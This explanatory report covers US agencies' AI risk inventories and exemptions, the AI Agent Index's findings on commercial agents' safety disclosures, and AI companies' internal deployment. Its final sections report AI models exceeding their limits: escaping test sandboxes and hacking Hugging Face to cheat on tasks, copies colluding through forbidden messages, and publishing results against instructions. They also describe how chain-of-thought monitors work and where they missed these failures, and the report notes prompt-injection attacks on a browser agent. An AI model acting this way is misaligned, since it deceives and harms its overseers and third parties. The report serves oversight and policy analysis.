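Part of the fall came from a rule change. In 2024 the higher-risk labels covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under Vought's definition, the AI's output has to be "a principal basis" for the decision. Agencies cited this change for more than half of the 32 downgrades, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Some of those tools help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

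Agencies also used the "principal basis" test to exempt uses in categories that Vought had presumed high-impact. The 2025 inventory lists 110 such exemptions, or about one for every four uses labelled high-impact. The ratio was far higher at Homeland Security, where 51 active uses were high-impact and 46 were exempted this way in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

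One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from arrest records and warrants to help ICE officers find people. Homeland Security argues that ELITE only produces addresses, and that officers check each lead before deciding what to do. The department gave similar reasons for most of its other exemptions, saying that the AI supports a decision but is not the principal basis for it.

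A footnote in Vought's memorandum supports this reading. He wrote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The distinction also makes practical sense. If every tool that contributed to an important decision were high-impact, agencies would have to assess ordinary search software as thoroughly as facial recognition, and might assess both badly.

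Critics think the test excludes too much. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it can be hard to say how much the decision rests on the AI. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

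Vought's own account of risk strengthens the critics' case. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he recognised that AI can cause harm when it "merely informs" a decision, or when it "silently declines to take an action". If a tool that ranks threats puts a real one at the bottom of the list, an agent may not read it in time, even though nobody decided to ignore it. A wrong address from ELITE could send officers to the wrong family's home. The test doesn't reliably separate dangerous uses from safe ones, though it may be a reasonable way to limit paperwork.

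Agencies could apply the test more convincingly by examining what their staff do with the output. Suppose officers visit 95 of every 100 addresses a tool returns, and usually have no other evidence that the person lives there. The tool would then be a principal basis for those visits, even if an officer approved each one. But OMB doesn't ask agencies for such figures.

The Department of Homeland Security was moving AI uses out of the higher-risk category before the "principal basis" test existed. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the department first classified 33% of its 2024 uses as safety- or rights-impacting, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended with about 20% in that category.

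Guidance from one agency can also affect how every other agency labels its AI uses. Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and screening job applicants. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised in August 2026 that AI *supporting* the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. Employers in New York City could use much the same argument to avoid the city's hiring law.

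Some downgrades are probably corrections. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, labelled Microsoft's general office assistant high-impact, then removed the label in April 2026. If staff use it mainly to draft and summarise documents, the first label was too cautious. A published risk score would make such changes easier to judge. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) cites Canada, which requires transparent risk scoring and an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions.

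### Before and after the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that agencies responded to the April deadline in very different ways. Veterans Affairs made the largest visible change. It filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to development.

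Brookings' figure of more than 85% almost certainly predates this update. There were only 445 high-impact uses at any stage, so 90 complete entries would be at least a fifth of those in operation, and at most 80% could have had missing information. The figure therefore describes how little agencies had reported around the deadline, before they updated their lists.

Other agencies made less progress, or changed the label instead:

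- The Energy Department relabelled the two high-impact uses it had in operation, both of them Microsoft office tools at Oak Ridge.
- The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system, and had not finished the safeguards for its one remaining high-impact use in operation.
- NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed no completed independent review.
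- The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two.

The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted an update nor responded to FedScoop. The Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had more than a year to prepare.

#### The FBI

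The FBI, part of the Justice Department, listed 50 uses of AI in January 2026 and labelled nine high-impact. These nine support tasks such as matching faces and fingerprints, translating languages and tracking vehicles. The technology reporter Hansen found that none had a finished impact assessment, and that monitoring and fail-safes were still in progress. All nine were already in operation, and outside companies the FBI did not name had built eight of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026).

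By August, Justice still hadn't posted an updated inventory. Vought's rule required the FBI to stop using any of the nine that still lacked a required safeguard after 3 April, unless it had a waiver. The public record doesn't show whether the FBI finished the safeguards or stopped using them. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, told a conference in August that the bureau had 139 approved uses and a review board that handles testing for each one. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) quotes an FBI spokesperson saying that the additional uses would appear in the next yearly inventory. The bureau may therefore have both more AI uses and more safeguards than it has disclosed.

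The contrast with Veterans Affairs shows that two agencies with dangerous uses differ greatly in how much they disclose, but not that the more dangerous uses have weaker safeguards. A missed cancer can do as much harm as a false facial match, and Veterans Affairs' entries are self-reported. Friedler noticed that the department's 2025 entries in OMB's combined file had less detail than its 2024 entries about how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses.

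#### Homeland Security

In January 2026, ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed every safeguard as "in progress", although officers had been using the app since May 2025. Vought had required agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying a high-impact tool, but had given them until April 2026 to document their compliance. In an update dated 12 June, ICE reported that it had set up sufficient monitoring, but it gave no monitoring results or error rate.

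The department posted a wider set of changes in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several changes that meant the requirements no longer applied to some uses.

| Use | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
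| CBP's mobile identity check for travellers | High-impact to exempt | None |
| Facial recognition search of visa records | High-impact to exempt | It is a search tool, not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's licence plate tracking | In operation to pilot | None |
| Airport security's "Answer Engine" screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None |

CBP deleted the safeguard information for its identity check, including an earlier statement that the check had an appeal process. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry. An agency should be able to correct a label, but deleting the record makes it impossible to tell whether travellers lost a safeguard or only the public description of it.

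ICE also deleted the safeguard fields for its licence plate tool, which had been in use since September 2025. Those fields had all read "in progress". The pilot label exempts the tool from most of the minimum practices only if ICE has limited its scale and duration. The inventory doesn't show whether ICE has done so.

Some of the July changes made the inventory more informative. ICE had listed a translation tool as not yet deployed, but now disclosed that it had been using the tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, and described the tool's risks and its efforts to reduce them. The department also retired some high-impact uses, including a score that ICE had used since 2019 to predict whether people would try to evade it while their immigration cases were pending. Retiring a tool removes its risks more completely than a safeguard would, but ICE may have dropped the score for other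 reasons. Wirtschafter guessed that it hadn't been much help.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February 2026, before any of these changes, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information. The inventory could meet this requirement with safeguards unfinished because "in progress" counts as an answer. The auditors did not establish whether the tools were accurate or what effects they had.

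*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the public still can't use the inventory to assess the risks of particular tools. Some tools may not appear in it. In an earlier audit, DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that officials had left out of the public list without a formal justification.

A safeguard that an agency reports as complete may depend on staff it no longer has. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, who said that the department lacks the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He would instead limit what AI agents can access and monitor them continuously. Rojas was speaking about AI in general, not the department's four high-impact uses, but such cuts could weaken human oversight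 without changing anything in the inventory.

### Waivers at Homeland Security

Agencies had made little use of waivers by April 2026. FedScoop described only one, in which the Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

Waivers may become more important at Homeland Security. A directive in force since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of people and its bans on other uses. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Bowman objected that the officer could waive a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

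The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so if the officer waives a minimum practice for a high-impact use, Vought's conditions should still apply, including the report to OMB and the public summary. But those conditions cover only waivers of Vought's minimum practices. The surveillance ban is in the department's own directive, so the officer might be able to lift it without telling anyone outside the department.

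The ban could soon affect a $125 million contract that ICE awarded in September. The contracted services would let ICE monitor a million people and try to identify crime and fraud before they happen. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that a capable chief AI officer could write a justification for almost any waiver.

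## Commercial AI agents and their safety documents

The federal inventory covers safeguards only for high-impact uses, but researchers have looked for the same safety information on every commercial AI agent they studied, whether users direct each step or only watch. Their records show what companies publish about their safeguards, which may not reflect how well those safeguards work.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent can take actions such as editing a file or buying a ticket. It combines a language model with software tools and a program that returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next action.

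### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to act without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the role the user plays. The table illustrates them with an invented company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers.

| Level | User's role | How the company pays invoices |
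|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user decides what to pay and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as finding an account number |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a large payment |
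| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Autonomy is a reasonable stand-in for inherent risk because a less involved user has fewer chances to stop a mistake. The user of a level 2 agent may notice a wrong account number before any money leaves the account, while a level 5 agent may repeat the error in hundreds of payments before anyone reads the log. Feng, McDonald and Zhang add that small errors can compound over many steps, and that more autonomous agents give attackers more ways to attack.

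But risk also depends on what the agent can do and where it operates. A highly autonomous agent is almost harmless if it can use only a calculator. A level 5 agent in a closed simulation may be safer than a level 2 agent with access to a bank account. Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. If a level 4 agent needs only one click from its user to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the click may not add much protection.

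An agent's level of autonomy partly reflects its safeguards. Having a user check each payment, for example, is a safeguard that also makes the agent less autonomous. If researchers ranked agents by autonomy and also counted approval steps as safeguards, they would find fewer safeguards at higher levels almost by definition. One study of commercial agents mostly avoids this problem by recording approval steps separately from safety information.

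### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 AI agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, selected from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. It had to be able to take at least three actions in a row by itself and to change things on a computer. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a prominent or highly valued developer.

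Twelve of the 30 products are chat agents, which people use through a conversation. Five are browser agents, which click and type on websites or operate a whole device. The other 13 are enterprise agents, mostly platforms that businesses use to build agents for tasks such as updating customer records.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each product, or 1,350 in total. Each took particular fields across all 30 products, so the same person judged every product on a given question. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry, and they resolved disagreements in 37 fields. They also used an AI model to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts but sent substantive comments on only four products.

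Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails, which are limits on harmful actions
- sandboxing, which isolates an agent so that its mistakes can't spread
- the kinds of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of the developer's own safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability
- a scheme for reporting security flaws
- known incidents or flaws

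The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" when they couldn't find anything and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. A safeguard marked "None found" may still exist, as with blanks in the federal inventory.

### Missing information in each group

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields.

| Group | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no information |
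|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | Levels 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | Levels 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents | Levels 3 to 5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Chat agents are the least autonomous and are missing the least information, which fits a pattern of disclosure falling as autonomy rises. But the pattern is inconsistent, because browser agents are the most autonomous yet are missing less information than enterprise agents. That gap is very small, and with three more empty fields, browser agents would have been missing the most.

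A caption in the first version of the paper swapped the labels for browser and enterprise agents, which made the link between autonomy and missing safety information look more consistent than it is. The caption gave browser agents 104 safety fields, but the five browser products have eight fields each, or 40 in total. A University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, then reported that browser agents had the highest autonomy and the most missing safety information, at 64%. The researchers have since corrected the caption.

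The researchers found no known incidents for 22 of the agents, and some of those may have had none, so an empty incident field isn't always a bad sign. Without that field, information is missing from 39% of the safety fields for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 65% for enterprise agents, so the order stays the same. Including the field can also make a poorly documented product look slightly better. Manus, a chat agent, had information in only one safety field, presumably the incident field, since the researchers list it among the eight agents with known incidents.

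Products in the same group can also differ greatly. The Index counts Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, Manus, and Moonshot AI's Kimi as chat agents. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while Manus and Kimi each had information in one.

### Four of the thirteen most autonomous agents

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, reports that 13 agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy and that only four of them disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

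The 31% rate among the 13 more autonomous agents would suggest that the most autonomous agents get the least scrutiny only if the rate among the other 17 were higher. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific evaluations for only four of all 30 agents. If those four are all among the 13, the rate for the other 17 is zero.

Disclosure is therefore poor everywhere, but it is *more* common among the most autonomous agents. If the four disclosing agents had been scattered at random among the 30, the chance of all four landing in the group of 13 would be

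*(13/30) × (12/29) × (11/28) × (10/27) = 0.026*

or about 1 in 38. This calculation treats the four as independent, although two of them come from OpenAI.

It also assumes that the researchers sorted the agents correctly, which is hard to check because the website neither names the 13 nor defines "frontier" autonomy. The AI Agent Index rates Codex at only autonomy levels 1 to 3, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use doesn't appear by name in the Index's list of 30 products. If both belonged in the less autonomous group, the rates would be 2 of 13 (15%) and 2 of 17 (12%). That difference would be negligible, but it still wouldn't be an inverse pattern.

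The zero also doesn't mean the other 17 products went untested. Ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers rated at levels 1 to 2, has no agent-specific evaluation, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry lists OpenAI's safety results for the underlying model, along with tests by four outside organisations. Such tests may cover most of the risk when a product mainly answers questions, but they cover less when the product can act, because dangerous behaviour can also come from the agent's tools, memory and planning.

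### Comet and ChatGPT Agent

Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is among the most autonomous products in the Index. Perplexity advertises it for jobs such as managing inboxes and tracking finances. Users can watch Comet work and stop it, but have little opportunity to steer it. The researchers couldn't decide between autonomy levels 4 and 5 because they never saw it ask for approval. ChatGPT Agent can also use websites, but OpenAI designed it to involve the user more.

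| | Comet | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Levels 4 to 5 | Levels 2 to 4 |
| Where it works | The user's browser | A separate virtual computer |
| User approval | None seen | Required for some steps, such as purchases |
| Defences against hidden instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's safety results | None found | Published |
| Outside testing | None found | Biological risks |

Agents that read websites are especially vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a command in a web page and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the browser company Brave found that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks. Comet also came under scrutiny for a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. Other researchers found that a malicious link could make Comet leak data from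 connected services.

ChatGPT Agent also reads untrusted pages, but an attack would have to get past more barriers. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise sensitive tasks. The agent also signs its web requests so that sites can verify where they come from. These barriers don't remove the risk, since users can connect the agent to their own files. OpenAI's safety document for the product, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), gives Google Drive as an example.

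Between Comet and ChatGPT Agent, the more autonomous product has fewer documented safeguards. But ChatGPT Agent is itself more autonomous than ordinary ChatGPT, and it has sandboxing and agent-specific tests that the Index doesn't record for ordinary ChatGPT. Staufer and colleagues chose Comet and ChatGPT Agent as case studies because of public interest, so the contrast between them shows how much products can differ but doesn't establish a trend.

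### Safeguards left to customers

Builder platforms divide responsibility between the company that sells the platform and the business that uses it. On HubSpot's Breeze, the business creates an agent by filling in a template and choosing its tools. HubSpot requires approval for the agent's actions by default, but the business can turn this off. The finished agent can then run at level 5, starting work whenever a record changes.

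Other platforms also leave important choices to their customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer optional guardrails, but their developers publish little about built-in ones. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandboxing. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n, whose agents can run without supervision.

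Neither HubSpot nor its customers can easily assess the whole risk of Breeze, because HubSpot can't foresee every use customers will make of it and customers can't inspect the model inside it. Breeze agents work mainly with a company's own databases and tools, which limits the possible damage. HubSpot hired an outside firm to try to break into the system, but published neither the methods nor the results.

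Enterprise platforms publish evidence that they meet data security standards, which is useful to a business worried about stolen customer records. But meeting those standards doesn't prevent an agent from making mistakes, such as sending 500 customers the wrong refund.

The Index has one entry for each builder platform, although one customer might use the platform to sort incoming emails and another to issue refunds without review. The finding that 66% of fields have no information therefore reflects only what platforms publish. Their customers may have added good safeguards or none.

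### Whether the developer explains the pattern

Large AI companies publish the most about safety and also build some of the most autonomous agents. They have more staff for testing and often commit to testing in their own safety frameworks. All four products with agent-specific evaluations come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their disclosure may have little to do with how autonomous the products are.

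Differences between the groups could also be explained by who developed the agents. Those three companies made seven of the 12 chat agents, one of the five browser agents and two of the 13 enterprise agents. Less information is missing for the groups in which they made a larger share of the agents.

Chat agents' better record seems to come largely from a few well-documented products. ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, Codex and Claude Code have only four empty safety fields between them. The other eight chat agents account for the group's other 38 empty fields. That is 59% of those eight agents' safety fields, almost the same as the rate for browser agents.

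Comparing products from a single company removes differences between developers. OpenAI has five in the Index.

| OpenAI product | Autonomy | Agent-specific evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Levels 1 to 2 | No |
| Codex | Levels 1 to 3 | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent | Levels 2 to 4 | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, a browser | Levels 2 to 4 | No |
| AgentKit, once deployed | Levels 3 to 5 | No |

Disclosure doesn't rise or fall steadily with autonomy across these five OpenAI products either. Atlas and AgentKit were the two newest products in the Index, so OpenAI may have had less time to document them. It may also have considered customers partly responsible for the safety of agents they build with AgentKit. Five products from one company are too few to establish how disclosure relates to autonomy, but they show that a large developer doesn't evaluate all its agents in the same way.

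Where a company is based may matter too. Only one of the five Chinese products had a published safety framework. The researchers searched in Mandarin as well as English, but they caution that companies may follow standards without publicly documenting that they do. There are too few products to separate the effects of autonomy, developer, country and product type.

### Disclosure and protection

Even a detailed safety document can omit whether a safeguard is in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique written shortly after that product's release, notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had implemented its "High" security controls. Outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim anyway. The critique also notes that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

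Full disclosure doesn't prevent misuse. Claude Code was the only product with information in every safety field, yet the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry records its connection to a cyber espionage campaign. That connection doesn't make it more dangerous than Manus or Kimi, whose developers published far less. Measuring how well safeguards hold up against determined attackers requires testing the models themselves.

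Some agents have stronger safeguards for their riskier actions than for their safer ones. Several programming agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and four browser agents ask before steps such as logging in or paying. Codex can only read files until the user marks a folder as trusted. It can then edit files there freely, but it must ask before working outside that folder. These safeguards depend on users reading the requests, though, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that users who lose interest may approve whatever appears. Claude Code users can avoid most requests by switching on automatic approval.

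### Changes in 2026

The researchers corrected the Index in 2026, but it still describes products as they were at the end of 2025. The number of agents with known incidents rose from five to eight, and the number of fields with no information rose from 198 to 227 out of 1,350. The Index also doesn't cover OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention and concern in early 2026.

The newer edition of the index also can't show whether disclosure is improving. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), likewise found far more information about what agents could do than about their safety, but it covered 67 systems under broader criteria, and only nine of its fields carried over unchanged.

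Some autonomy ratings are probably out of date. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a July post about programming with agents, describes work that continues in the background and agents that approve other agents' actions. It cites Claude Code and Codex as examples of the shift towards this way of working. If one agent approves another's actions, a product may still formally have an approval step even though its user has become an observer.

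Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a way to measure autonomy directly. Testers would have an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually give it more help until it reached a pass mark. The help it needed would determine its autonomy level. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Researchers could use the certificates to compare safeguards across levels without relying on companies' product descriptions. Researchers would also need access to agents that the public can't use, including those that AI companies run internally, which the Index leaves out.

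## Models in training, testing and use inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models before their customers can. Employees have the models write software, run experiments and analyse data. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released outside the company.

Training and testing raise similar concerns, because a model can already act at those stages. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, often by running programs and using software tools, and receives a score. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour nobody intended.

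### Wide access and few witnesses

A customer's chatbot can't edit its developer's code, but an internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and launch training runs (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Employees may also use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, while customers get models trained to refuse harmful requests. If an internal model helps build its successor, its mistakes could also end up in a product that millions of people use.

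When a public product misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, but outsiders usually learn only what the company chooses to tell them about an internal model's misbehavior.

Companies have reasons to accept weaker safeguards for models inside the company. They know who their employees are and control the computers the models run on. They also need to find out how much harm a model could do, and they can't test how well it hacks if it refuses to try.

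These reasons are convincing for deliberate misuse. A few of a public model's millions of users may want help with a weapon, and the company doesn't know which ones. A few thousand employees are much less likely to include such a person, though Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could still misuse an internal system. But vetting employees doesn't stop a model from taking harmful actions nobody asked for, and those actions can do more damage when the model can reach more systems. A model used inside the company can therefore pose a greater risk of unrequested harm than the same model released to the public, even if its risk of misuse is lower.

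### A warning without evidence

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that internal deployment needed its own rules. The most capable models will always exist first inside the companies that build them. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer for research than as a product, because it would help the company build the next model sooner. Companies may therefore keep their best models to themselves for longer.

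Stix and colleagues worried most that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might gain influence over the systems that train and check later models, or that a company might gain enormous economic and political power before governments noticed.

They were much less sure that companies gave internal models weaker safeguards. They called it "plausible" in theory that companies used these models with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but acknowledged there was no public evidence either way.

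Later that year, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) provided a little evidence by surveying companies about the safeguards they required before broad internal use. One company said it had no formal requirements, and another said it required the same risk management for internal use as for external use. OpenAI pointed to the "Critical" threshold in its framework, which triggers safeguards during development, and said that none of its models had reached it.

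### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper examined how three sets of rules and one proposal dealt with internal deployment as of January 2026.

| Rules | Duties that reach internal use | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | No register of developers |
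| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | No protection for whistleblowers |
| Proposed US federal act | Developers must hand over code, data and models on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment doesn't apply until a model leaves the developer's custody |

The two state laws deal with internal use most directly. They require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could argue that 500 engineers using a model every day are still testing it.

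European law probably covers most internal deployment, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. Companies still have considerable freedom to set their own risk tiers and could class internal use as low risk.

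Internal models can also change faster than they are reviewed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it has nothing to report until the next quarterly summary.

Regulators would struggle to check any of this. The state laws entitle them to summaries but not the underlying test results. Under the federal proposal they could demand much more, but only from companies they already knew were covered, and they would have little reason to ask a company that never releases its model. Incident reports would reveal a failure but not the months of poorly guarded work that led to it.

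The law therefore requires less outside scrutiny when companies use a powerful model internally than when they release it, though a company could still protect its internal work well. OpenAI's accounts of its failures in 2026 give a better idea of what one company did.

### An early failure that monitoring caught

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group of employees used it. In one task, the model published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers.

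OpenAI had not seen these failures in its standard tests, but it noticed them because it was monitoring the model, and it paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that could follow and pause a whole session, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so they are only a rough test.

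OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 as an example of how limited, monitored use can make a model safer. That same day, its investigators connected OpenAI's models to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, in sandboxes meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past these controls and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

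The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some copies already had the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the answer alone wouldn't count. A few recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

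OpenAI missed several chances to stop it:

- In late May, one of its teams saw a model using the unauthorised messages and gaining forbidden internet access during training.
- On 5 July, the security team opened an investigation after an outage. Its leaders did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed after repairs.
- From 10 July, the models attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
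- On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems finally led investigators to the models.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and that alert.

### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the attack. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of trouble. Before July, OpenAI used this monitoring on many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and on a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the incident.

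This was partly deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company considered internal deployments and advanced training runs its highest-risk work because they combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. It concentrated its monitoring there and left some other work that involved tools unmonitored. OpenAI had tried to match its safeguards to risk but had underestimated the risk of its tests.

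The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers, such as automatic review of a model's actions. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise other systems during such tests, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. Safeguards that OpenAI already had could therefore have prevented most of these attempts.

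OpenAI had removed some of these protections to fully test the models' hacking abilities. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, but not to leave out monitoring, which can be done without making a model less capable. Monitoring also becomes more important as a test gives a model more freedom.

The sandbox was also a safeguard, and OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the tests of the model depended heavily on it. Once one copy of the model found a weakness, that copy could share it with the others, so running more copies made a serious failure more likely.

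OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Better monitors might not have been enough either, because an employee team saw early signs during training and the warning didn't lead the company to stop the work.

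### The August pause and the cost of monitoring

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "Critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, in which a model comparable in scale to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. The "Critical" threshold was therefore a poor guide to when internal work needed more protection.

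On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also made monitoring compulsory for more of its internal work.

| Internal work | Monitoring before the incident | Monitoring required by August |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reinforcement learning | Many runs | All runs with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
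| Tests with tools | Not the tests in the incident | All, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| Other use of Astra with tools | Not stated | All |

The new system starts with a detector that takes little compute and checks the model's internal activity at every step. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the whole session. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, employees are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous model might therefore keep running for an hour after the monitoring first detects a problem.

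OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. At that rate, a company with no spare capacity could run only about 83% (1/1.2) as many tests with monitoring as without it. The actual figure varies a good deal between kinds of work, but the extra computing gives a company racing its competitors a reason to monitor only the work it considers most dangerous.

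### Another pause in September

The stricter rules did not prevent another failure. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration because a new model may behave in ways that no earlier model did.

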